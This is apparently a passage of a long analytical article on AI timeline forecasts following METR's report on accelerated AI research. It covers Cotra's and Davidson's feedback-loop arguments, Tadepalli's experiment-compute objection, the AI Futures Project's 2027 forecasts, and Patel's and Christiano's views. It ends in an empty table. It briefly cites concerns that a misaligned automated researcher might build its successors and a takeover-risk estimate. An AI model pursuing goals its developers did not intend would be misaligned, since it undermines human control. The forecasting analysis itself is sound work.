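So far the calculation describes only the present. Cotra then argues that a reasonable default is to expect better models to speed up researchers further, and those researchers to produce the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but this is not Cotra's forecast.

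A simple series shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the past year, and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress as the last. Since progress now arrives twice as fast, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total time for these further doublings never exceeds a year, however many there are. After five further doublings, the pace is 64 times the historical rate, so each month brings more progress than five years did at that rate.

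Small changes in how much progress each doubling is assumed to require have large effects on the timeline. Five doublings take a little over two years if each requires 1.5 times as much progress as the one before, but five years if each requires twice as much, because every doubling then takes a year. Even the fastest version of the calculation gives only a pace, and METR's figures do not address how much progress separates today's models from superintelligence.

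No one has shown that the pace is compounding, either. METR's straight-line fit describes a faster but constant pace, and the data are too sparse to confirm dprkay's suggestion that the pace is still rising. The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year therefore relies more on a theory of how research works than on any trend in the scores.

### When software progress feeds on itself

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has long worked on that theory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what happens once AI does all AI research and the chip supply stays fixed. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

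Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research labour that the same chips supply. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades. In the simplest version, where only labour limits research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes four months, the results are:

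| Returns to research (r) | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | about 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | about 340 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Real research also needs compute for experiments and time to train new models, and Eth and Davidson say both requirements could slow progress.

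One of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November was a toy model by Davidson. It predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only singularity occurs, meaning that software progress keeps accelerating without more chips. They infer that a SAR would arrive sometime in 2027. The result resembles Cotra's naive extrapolation, but the model assumes that the acceleration sustains itself, which is the claim that most needs evidence. The model is useful only for estimating how fast progress would be if that assumption holds.

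*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two conclusions that people might draw from METR's report. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and Davidson considers the evidence for this strong. The other is that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. After breaking the feedback loop into three links, Davidson updated only moderately towards this second conclusion.

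Davidson now thinks that research labour increases much more strongly with model capability, because AI's contribution to research labour rose a great deal while scores on the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.

The link from more labour to more total research effort has changed less. If compute for experiments were a very tight bottleneck, extra labour would hardly have helped Anthropic, so the doubled pace counts against that view. It does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. In the 12 November version of the post, Davidson wrote that the speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but six days later revised this to say that it counts against the most extreme one. The later wording is better, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experiment compute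 the company added.

The remaining step is how research effort leads to more capable models. Davidson takes METR's view that non-AI factors contributed in late 2025 as a sign that the same effort now achieves somewhat more.

Sceptics who accept that progress sped up but doubt that AI caused it have to explain the extra progress another way. If they say research became more productive, that also strengthens the feedback loop. The only other explanation Davidson allows is that other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster than before.

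Past rates of algorithmic progress may also overstate what software alone can do, because some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new model design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes training runs that are 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If training compute stopped growing, researchers would lose further gains like these. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

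Davidson thinks the loop "could still go either way" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Davidson still expects full automation of research to make progress much faster than today, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Karthik Tadepalli questioned Cotra's calculation on a point that Davidson had left open. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position as new evidence emerged. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the doubled pace, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation, like Tadepalli's earlier one, had assumed that experiment compute stayed on trend.

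Greenblatt's model would give an overall pace of 1.24x if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on trend and nothing else changed. The doubling is in the amount of compute, not its growth rate. If a company's experiment compute grew ninefold in a year instead of threefold, it would end the year with three times the trend amount, and the formula would give about 1.4x.

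Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth in experiment compute is extremely likely. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more good ideas to test, so each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable. A company would then be "crazy" not to give its researchers more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), which Tadepalli published six days later, assumes that Anthropic scaled experiment compute in proportion to AI uplift. Under that assumption, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

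Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute rise together, each has to increase 2.5-fold, whereas labour alone would have to increase 5.3-fold. Kwa's central estimate for the spring is an uplift of 2.5x, so doubling the pace no longer requires anything extraordinary of the researchers.

The share of the increase credited to AI, however, depends on how one counts. Adding only the 2.5x labour uplift to the old situation raises the pace to 1.44x, which is 44% of the full increase from 1x to 2x. Removing the uplift from the new situation lowers the pace from 2x to 1.34x, so AI accounts for 66%. Both methods are legitimate, because labour and compute reinforce each other. If Anthropic bought or reassigned the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably also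 credit AI with part of the compute's effect.

Tadepalli's argument shows that Anthropic had reason to give its researchers more chips for experiments, but there is no public figure for how many it gave them. Anthropic also needs chips to train models and serve customers, so it may not have been able to give researchers as many as they could use. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not and still guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, which partly answers the argument. But METR's public conclusions single out training compute and don't make clear how it allowed for experiments.

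The objection matters more for the extrapolation than for the present pace. AI labour can grow as fast as models improve, but experiment compute depends on chips, power and money. If much of the acceleration came from an unusual increase in experiment compute, sustaining it would require similar increases, and the pace would compound more slowly than in Cotra's naive case. Tadepalli also thinks the objection strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

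### What a sevenfold uplift would imply

Tadepalli's other objection is that the required uplift is too large to believe. The earlier explainer had used an uplift of 7x to get an AI-driven pace of about 1.6x. (Greenblatt's formula alone gives about 2.3x for that uplift, so the lower figure presumably allows for ideas having become harder to find.) On reflection, Tadepalli found that a 7x uplift has "insane" implications. It would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI.

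The arithmetic is right, given its assumptions. The 98% assumes that a larger staff speeds up work only by the square root of its size, so having 49 times as many researchers would be equivalent to making each one 7 times as fast. A company with a 7x uplift could therefore lose 1 − 1/7², or about 98%, of its researchers and still do as well as the full staff would without AI. The 91% comes from Greenblatt's weights, under which a company that lost 91% of its experiment compute would lose about as much algorithmic progress as a 7x uplift adds. For Cotra's 10x uplift, the share of researchers would be 99%.

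OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question. In the survey, which Tadepalli cites from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x. By the square-root rule, a 1.3x uplift offsets the loss of 1 − 1/1.3², or 41%, of staff, and giving up 30% of compute corresponds to 1.34x. The two questions were worded differently, so the close match between the answers is some reason to take them seriously. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.3x uplift raises the overall pace by only about 10%.

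The 1.3x figure understates AI's total effect because it is measured against GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be with no AI, the total speedup would be about 2x and the overall pace about 1.3x, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising for Anthropic. For the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers 5.4 times as fast, far above Greenblatt's estimate for the later Mythos Preview. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

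Anthropic's researchers may get more from their models than OpenAI's do. Cotra's post also suggests a reply to the 98% figure, since it accepts that no amount of hiring could have matched the uplift. If extra people add so little, a company could lose a great many of them without slowing down much, which makes the figure less absurd. The 98% figure also relies on applying the square-root rule to a fifty-fold change in staff, and nobody has tested the rule that far. The compute figure is harder to dismiss because it doesn't use the rule.

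The polls that seem to support a high uplift may overstate it. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a 5x speed-up, but only for one short stretch of work that was unusually well suited to AI. The polls' wording may also have inflated the answers, since people who readily report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim that they are 1,100% more productive.

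Anthropic could narrow this disagreement with fairly little effort by asking its researchers OpenAI's question with no AI at all as the alternative. Redwood Research had asked in April for a careful survey of employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, preferably run by an outside party. Greenblatt expected the answer to change minds in both directions.

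## The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report, without waiting for better data on uplift. Lifland and colleagues announced that all six of them now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI, which they describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. They warned that the update, written in a hurry, might contain modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

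Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters would like one. They think AI companies are not on track to align a SAR (make its goals reliably match what its developers intend), and that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training one. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies followed that advice and no SAR appeared in 2027, this would not count against the forecast.

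### How far each author moved

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, which put his median at the end of 2028. The forecasters' new medians reportedly run from May to November 2027, so his moved at least 13 months earlier in less than three months. When he shared the update on X, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast.

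In August, Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he found overconfident. A SAR must be able to do everything an Automated Coder can, so his August forecast implied at most a 60% chance of a SAR by January 2030. He now thinks a SAR will probably exist by January 2028.

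In April, Lifland's median for a TED-AI was about mid-2033. The group changed its dates only slightly in August. The lowest chance any author now gives a TED-AI arriving before 2028 is 35%.

"Likely in 2027" covers different levels of confidence. An author whose median is November 2027 gives only slightly better than even odds that a SAR will arrive by the end of that year. Mowshowitz disagrees with the team and puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", so he may be only a few percentage points below the team's most cautious member. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries more that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario.

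### From METR's figures to 1.7x

The AI Futures Project's model predicts the speed-up from AI alone, so the team needed a figure for that. It estimated 1.7x for early November 2026, based on METR's estimate of the pace and its guess about AI's share.

The AECI's 1.9x slope gives almost exactly that figure, and the rounder judgement of 2x gives slightly more. The result depends much more on the 80% share attributed to AI. If that share were 40%, a doubled pace would imply an acceleration from AI of only 1.3x or 1.4x.

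According to 凤凰网, the team acknowledged that there is much less public evidence for the 80% share, and so for the 1.7x, than for the 1.9x, which is supported by a public curve.

Lifland and colleagues also stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 1.7x would raise the overall pace to just over 1.2x, and an overall pace of 1.7x would require a labour uplift of about 3.7x.

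### What "five months ahead" compares

The update's most quoted comparison is that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario has no figure directly comparable to 1.7x. It describes OpenBrain making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, but that figure doesn't measure overall progress.

The team therefore used its current model to reproduce the rough course of the scenario. In that reproduction, AI speeds up overall progress by 1.7x around April 2027, five months after early November 2026.

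This is hard to reconcile with the group's own grading of the scenario. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used. At 75%, the 19 months since publication would equal about 14 months in the scenario. November 2026 would then correspond to the scenario's June 2026 on the general grading, but to its April 2027 on AI's contribution to research.

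AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Within three months, it went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. AI's contribution may really have jumped in the autumn, the August estimate may have been too low, or METR's guess may be too high. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. In any case, "five months ahead" describes a single quantity, so the update does not establish that the world as a whole has overtaken the scenario.

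### The simple extrapolations

The AI Futures Project estimated the date of a SAR in several ways. Most of its methods extend a recent trend without allowing for AI to speed up research any further, which by itself should make the estimated dates too late.

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
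| Labour uplift | Employees' estimates of their own speed-up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point, trusting employees' estimates | The rising effect of each point on research speed | December 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | The same, with a steeper rise | July 2027 |
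| AI Futures Model, given 1.7x in November 2026 | Simulated histories with a feedback loop | February 2027 |

Davidson's toy model also points to 2027, but only if software progress keeps accelerating by itself.

#### Research taste

The first method estimates how good AI's research judgement is now, assumes it keeps improving at the recent rate, and finds the date when it matches that of the best humans. The answer is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters.

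Those parameters are hard to measure. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all assumed that the best researchers' taste was worth about four times a median researcher's. They differed more on how fast AI's taste was improving, with Kokotajlo's estimate about 30% above Lifland's and Halstead's in between. Lifland had just raised his because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, its preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Much of a research director's job consists of tasks without such answers.

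The basic version of the method depends only on the faster pace lasting, not on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. So a reader who credits much of the recent speed-up to experiment compute, as Tadepalli does, can't dismiss the method just by lowering AI's share, but would have to argue that the extra compute was a one-off and that the pace will fall back.

If the line starts in September 2026, the two dates are 10 and 12 months away. At half the pace, they would be 20 and 24 months away, in May and September 2028. Both are still earlier than Kokotajlo's August median, so the doubled pace cannot fully explain the new forecasts. The method must also either start from a higher estimate of AI's current judgement than the August simulations did, or leave out obstacles that they included.

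#### Self-reported labour uplift

Extending the growth in employees' self-reported uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. Kokotajlo's August parameters illustrate this kind of calculation, although he was forecasting the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the calculation extends the excess over 1x. He assumed that AI made coding 2x as fast, that this excess doubled every five months, and that a 20x uplift would be enough for an Automated Coder. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

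Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on the doubling time he assumes for uplift. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x had doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. With that figure, Kokotajlo's calculation would give November 2027. He chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

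The October polls fit the faster rate better. A rise from about 4x in April to 12x in October takes the excess over 1x from 3 to 11, a doubling roughly every 3.2 months. This estimate depends on the polls being accurate, and Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too high. But they also suspect that an exponential is too conservative, even aside from the fact that it leaves out further automation.

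#### Anthropic's automation levels

Another method used data from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. To measure the first, it sorted its own research tasks by level of automation and charted how the share at each level had changed. Extending those trends gives a SAR in late 2027.

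Benjamin Todd also extrapolated the automation levels. Separately, he converted ECI scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this conversion greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the automation chart does not imply superintelligence is anywhere close. The share of tasks at the highest level, level 5, is still 0%. As far as he can tell, even level 5 means only that AI can do a single task with full autonomy, which falls well short of building its own successor. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential, and they would remain a bottleneck.

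He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

This is a weakness in the method. A SAR is defined as able to replace an entire research staff, so the work between the tasks counts in full. A share that has stayed at 0% also gives no trend to extrapolate, so the late-2027 date has to rely on movement through the lower levels. The software precedent is less decisive, because present coding agents are far from an Automated Coder by the AI Futures Project's definition. The project would expect companies to still need their engineers at this stage.

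#### Uplift per point on the index

The last of these methods estimates how much faster research becomes with each point AI gains on the ECI. Uplift reported in the polls tripled between April and October, while Anthropic's own index was rising by about 29 points a year. If the polls are accurate, uplift grew by roughly 8% per point.

Lifland and colleagues infer that this percentage has been rising and assume that it will keep rising linearly, which makes uplift grow faster than exponentially. If employees' estimates of their uplift over time are accurate, this extrapolation gives a SAR in December 2027. If instead AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the entire gain came in the last 12 months, so the percentage rose more steeply and the date moves up to July 2027.

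A reader who suspects the early self-reports are too high therefore gets an earlier date. But the calculation assumes that AI now provides a large speed-up. A reader who thinks the latest self-reports are inflated as well would get a later date.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model includes a feedback loop that the simple extrapolations leave out. It uses a leading AI company's effective compute to estimate how much of the coding AI can do and how good AI's research taste is. More coding labour and better research taste speed up the company's software progress with the experiment compute it has, and better software in turn raises effective compute.

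The August version added a delay to this loop, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. The delay made the fastest routes to superintelligence less likely.

The model also requires an estimate of how capable an Automated Coder would be. The authors originally based this on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a coding staff, or whether any finite length would be enough. In August they added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. They had noticed that the leading company's revenue rose about tenfold with every 15 points on the ECI. Each author weighted the three methods, and as a group they trusted uplift most, because it is clearer what level of uplift an Automated Coder would bring.

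None of the parameters has a known value, so each author gives a range for each one, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The forecast is the spread of dates in the simulations. Fewer than 4% of the August simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

### Keeping only the histories that fit

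For the November update, the AI Futures Project kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated history that did not match its reading of METR's estimate. For instance, if 300 out of 10,000 histories had reached about 1.7x in November 2026, only those 300 would count towards the forecast. The median date for a SAR among the remaining histories was February 2027.

The February date is earlier than the research-taste method's for two reasons. First, the surviving histories usually start with better research taste, because a history whose AI has poor taste is unlikely to reach 1.7x by November. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Second, the model includes further speedups in research from AI, which the straight line leaves out.

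The AI Futures Project then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This matches Todd's estimate for Mythos Preview in the spring. The added condition moves the forecast dates for a SAR later, because in most of the histories that reach 1.7x in November, AI's contribution had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x would imply.

The part of the pace above 1x grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the May figure had been 1.1x, that part would have grown from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling about every 2.1 months. By February, the pace would reach 2.3x at the first rate and almost 2.9x at the second. Fixing the May figure at 1.2x removes many of the steepest paths. It also makes the forecast depend on an estimate for a month when METR was not yet working inside Anthropic.

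The filter treats the 1.7x as if it were a measured value. At the bottom of METR's range for the overall pace, AI alone would account for about 1.24x, only slightly more than the AI Futures Project's figure for May.

If someone initially put the chance that the true figure was at least 1.7x at 4%, and METR would have guessed this high 60% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it was lower, METR's guess should raise that chance to 20%. That is a large change, but a lower figure is still four times as likely.

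The forecasters could reply that the 4% never deserved much trust. It came from the part of the model with the weakest evidence, and a result to which the model gave such a low probability is itself a reason to doubt the model. This seems right, but it also gives reason to doubt the February date. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few histories that happened to fit are not obviously a better guide to what comes next. The forecasters seem to have discounted the date accordingly, since their own medians are three to nine months later.

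### Why the model had been wrong

Lifland and colleagues examined the model's parameters and structure for the source of the error. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI systems just short of the Automated Coder milestone.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the model and lengthened the group's timelines, partly because it lowered the estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. If METR's guess is right, AI is speeding up research substantially at that stage, and some of the lengthening was a mistake.

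The model's treatment of coding depends partly on the mix of easy and hard tasks. In one version, AI takes over most coding early, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. In another, nearly all tasks require similar levels of capability. Two models could use the same estimate of how much AI helped in August and the same requirements for an Automated Coder, yet produce very different forecasts for the period between.

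The August inputs, which included ECI growth of 15 points a year, may also have been too low. That rate is close to Anthropic's on its own index before October 2025, and about half Anthropic's rate afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks and Anthropic is only one company. Halstead had also warned in August that the model's input data dated from the previous December, and that he had since begun to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. He also mentioned rumours of unused potential in pretraining, which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

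The forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. If the model underestimated how much near-complete coding automation helps, the speed-up should continue as coding agents improve. If progress in 2026 benefited from a backlog of easy gains in pretraining, it could slow once companies have used them up. The filtered model can distinguish these cases only if its parameters represent both.

### How much the agreement between methods is worth

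Nearly all the methods give a date in 2027, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it appears to. The labour-uplift method and one version of the uplift-per-point method use employees' estimates of their own speed-up. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the authors used the filtered simulations to decide which of its settings were plausible. The filter is based on METR's guess about AI's share.

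Most of the data, including the automation levels, also comes from Anthropic. If the company was unusually slow before October 2025, or if its employees interpret "uplift" generously, several of the dates would all move later. The results are better read as different extrapolations from one company's recent record than as independent estimates of when a SAR will arrive.

The group had relied on this kind of agreement before. In August Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date for an Automated Coder, and that comparing events with *AI 2027* gave a similar one. He took this as some reason for more confidence and narrowed his forecast slightly. Less than three months later, his median for a SAR moved by more than a year. The group had also acknowledged in August that it might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing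 views, although it had tried not to look at the results first.

The 2027 date does not depend on assuming an explosive feedback loop, because a straight-line extrapolation also gives a date in that year. This makes the forecast harder to dismiss than Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each doubling of the pace comes sooner than the last. A critic has to dispute the data, the expectation that the faster pace will continue, or the level of judgement that a SAR would need. The last of these has received the least attention, and P-Zero's tests on verifiable tasks do not settle it.

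### Whether a TED-AI would follow quickly

The forecast for a TED-AI depends on a further step beyond a SAR. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence has no bearing on this step, because METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that automated research would soon lead to superintelligence.

They argue that progress beyond a SAR depends on things outside an AI company, such as data from other fields. A SAR might invent a much better way to train models within days. But to build an AI that outperforms the best surgeons, negotiators or managers, the company might still need examples of their work and feedback on how their decisions turned out, and some of that feedback takes months or years to arrive. Many such tasks are also "fuzzy", meaning experts disagree about what counts as doing them well. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only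 to well-specified tasks, so it is least informative about fuzzy ones. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck generally plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

In the AI Futures Model, a TED-AI comes after a SAR. Once AI can do all the research, the feedback loop is at its strongest, and better algorithms raise capability past the level of a SAR. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI and so quickly end up with a TED-AI.

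In August some of the forecasters expected the later stages to go even faster than in the model. Lifland shortened them because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In many of his simulations, Halstead capped the time from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI at two, five or ten years, chosen at random. In a quarter of his simulations he also set a minimum of six months, because real AI research has more steps than the model includes and some may have to happen one after another.

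The model does not represent data separately. It implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, as Lifland acknowledged in August. He guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least in the cases Tadepalli has in mind, where AI-generated data is not a full substitute for real data. The two agree that the bottleneck could exist but disagree about how much it would matter.

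The update's probabilities imply that if a SAR is developed by the end of 2027, a TED-AI will probably be developed by then too. Because a TED-AI would also meet the definition of a SAR, the chance of this is the probability of a TED-AI by that date divided by the probability of a SAR. If the most cautious author, who gives a TED-AI 35%, gives a SAR 55%, the result is 64%. If the most confident, who gives a TED-AI 65%, gives a SAR 85%, it is 76%. The SAR figures are illustrative.

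Tadepalli is right that METR's report cannot support a figure like that. Someone who accepts a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, but sees only a 30% chance that a TED-AI would follow by then, should give a TED-AI an 18% chance by that date. That is about half the low end of the team's range, and METR found no evidence against it.

The report is still evidence about when a TED-AI will arrive. Someone who expected a SAR in 2030 and a TED-AI five years later, and who now expects the SAR at the end of 2027, should move the TED-AI to the end of 2032. Only someone who thinks progress would stop short of a TED-AI has no reason to change that forecast. Tadepalli also says the team predicts superintelligence in 2027, but the team's published odds are for a TED-AI, and the project defines superintelligence as a further step.

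## Individuals who brought their forecasts forward

The AI Futures Project had published dated forecasts for well over a year before its November revision. Most of the other people who moved their dates that month gave a date or a probability in an essay, an interview or a blog post, and few had previously given a number for the same event. That makes it harder to tell how far they moved than what they now expect. Several had also begun to change their minds before 5 November, so METR's report cannot account for all of their change.

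### Dwarkesh Patel and the argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers and executives. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to be as good as the best humans at AI research in a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 but "plausibly as early as next year".

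These two events are close to a SAR and a TED-AI, so Patel uses "superintelligence" for a less capable system than the AI Futures Project does. His date may also have moved less than the essay's tone suggests. The better part of a decade is more than five years, which would have put superintelligence in 2031 at the earliest. If he was then thinking of 2032, 2030 is only two years sooner. His view of how soon it could happen changed more. He now finds 2027 plausible, which he says he didn't believe even a couple of months ago.

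Patel says his rethinking took place over the previous three months, which means it began around mid-August. He attributes it to debates with other people and to AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked. METR's report is one of three pieces of evidence he gives that AI already speeds up AI research. The other two date from September. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude "led" more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

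METR's figure is the only one of the three that measures the pace of progress. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure how much the companies use AI, which can grow much faster than the benefits. But the essay's case would be almost as strong without the METR report, because most of it comes from mathematics.

#### How the argument works

Patel starts with how quickly language models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though some people say nobody had tried very hard to solve those before. They then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

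He then considers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite lesson, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept such as group theory far more than the answer to an isolated question. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they do not need a theory of why it works. Patel notes that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory.

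So although working through a long list of conjectures is of limited value to mathematicians, the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable to an AI company. Patel thinks many of the available gains are of this kind. Finding them takes persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and current models are unusually good at both.

His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its main component, attention, as a better way to parallelise training and pass information across long sequences. If Douglas is right, researchers were slow to combine ideas they already had, and a tireless system trying many combinations might have found the transformer two years sooner.

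#### Where the analogy is weaker

The example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 could have combined known ideas in many ways, but most of the results would have been useless, and people don't write essays about those. The example still suggests that the field was short of people trying things rather than of computing power, which would support giving labour a high weight in formulas like Greenblatt's. But testing a new design in 2015 took a tiny fraction of the computing power that a leading company now uses, so the balance may have changed since then.

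The cost of checking is a more serious difference. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 ideas and one in a thousand is good. If the ideas are formal proofs, a computer can pick out the ten good ones for very little money. If they are changes to a training recipe, someone has to train a model to test each one. At $1,000 a run, that costs $10 million, and the ideas that pass still need much larger runs, because what works in a small model may not work in a big one. An AI that could tell which tenth of the ideas to test would cut the cost of the small runs to $1 million.

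Patel makes a strong case that AI will soon devise and run experiments faster than any human staff. How much faster models then improve depends on the compute available for experiments and on how well AI chooses what to test. The ability to choose well is research taste, so Patel's argument removes less of the need for judgement than it first appears to. P-Zero's preliminary results on research taste are some evidence in Patel's favour.

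The mathematical proofs also support Patel's first forecast, of automated AI research, much better than his second, of AI that matches the best experts in every field. Mathematics is the clearest case of a field with checkable answers, a feature that AI research largely shares but much other expert work does not. To get from the first forecast to the second, Patel relies on the claim that automation will compress a huge amount of progress into a single year. Tadepalli disputes the same step in the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the proofs do little to settle that dispute.

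Patel's essay is not fully independent of that forecast either. He thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and two other people for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing.

### What Paul Christiano's probabilities refer to

Three days later Patel published an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

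Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and OpenAI is one of the companies he was discussing. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views.

Christiano gave several estimates that are easy to confuse. Most come from his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. The three-year estimate comes from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which he had opened about a week earlier. The 50% figure comes from a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

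| Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
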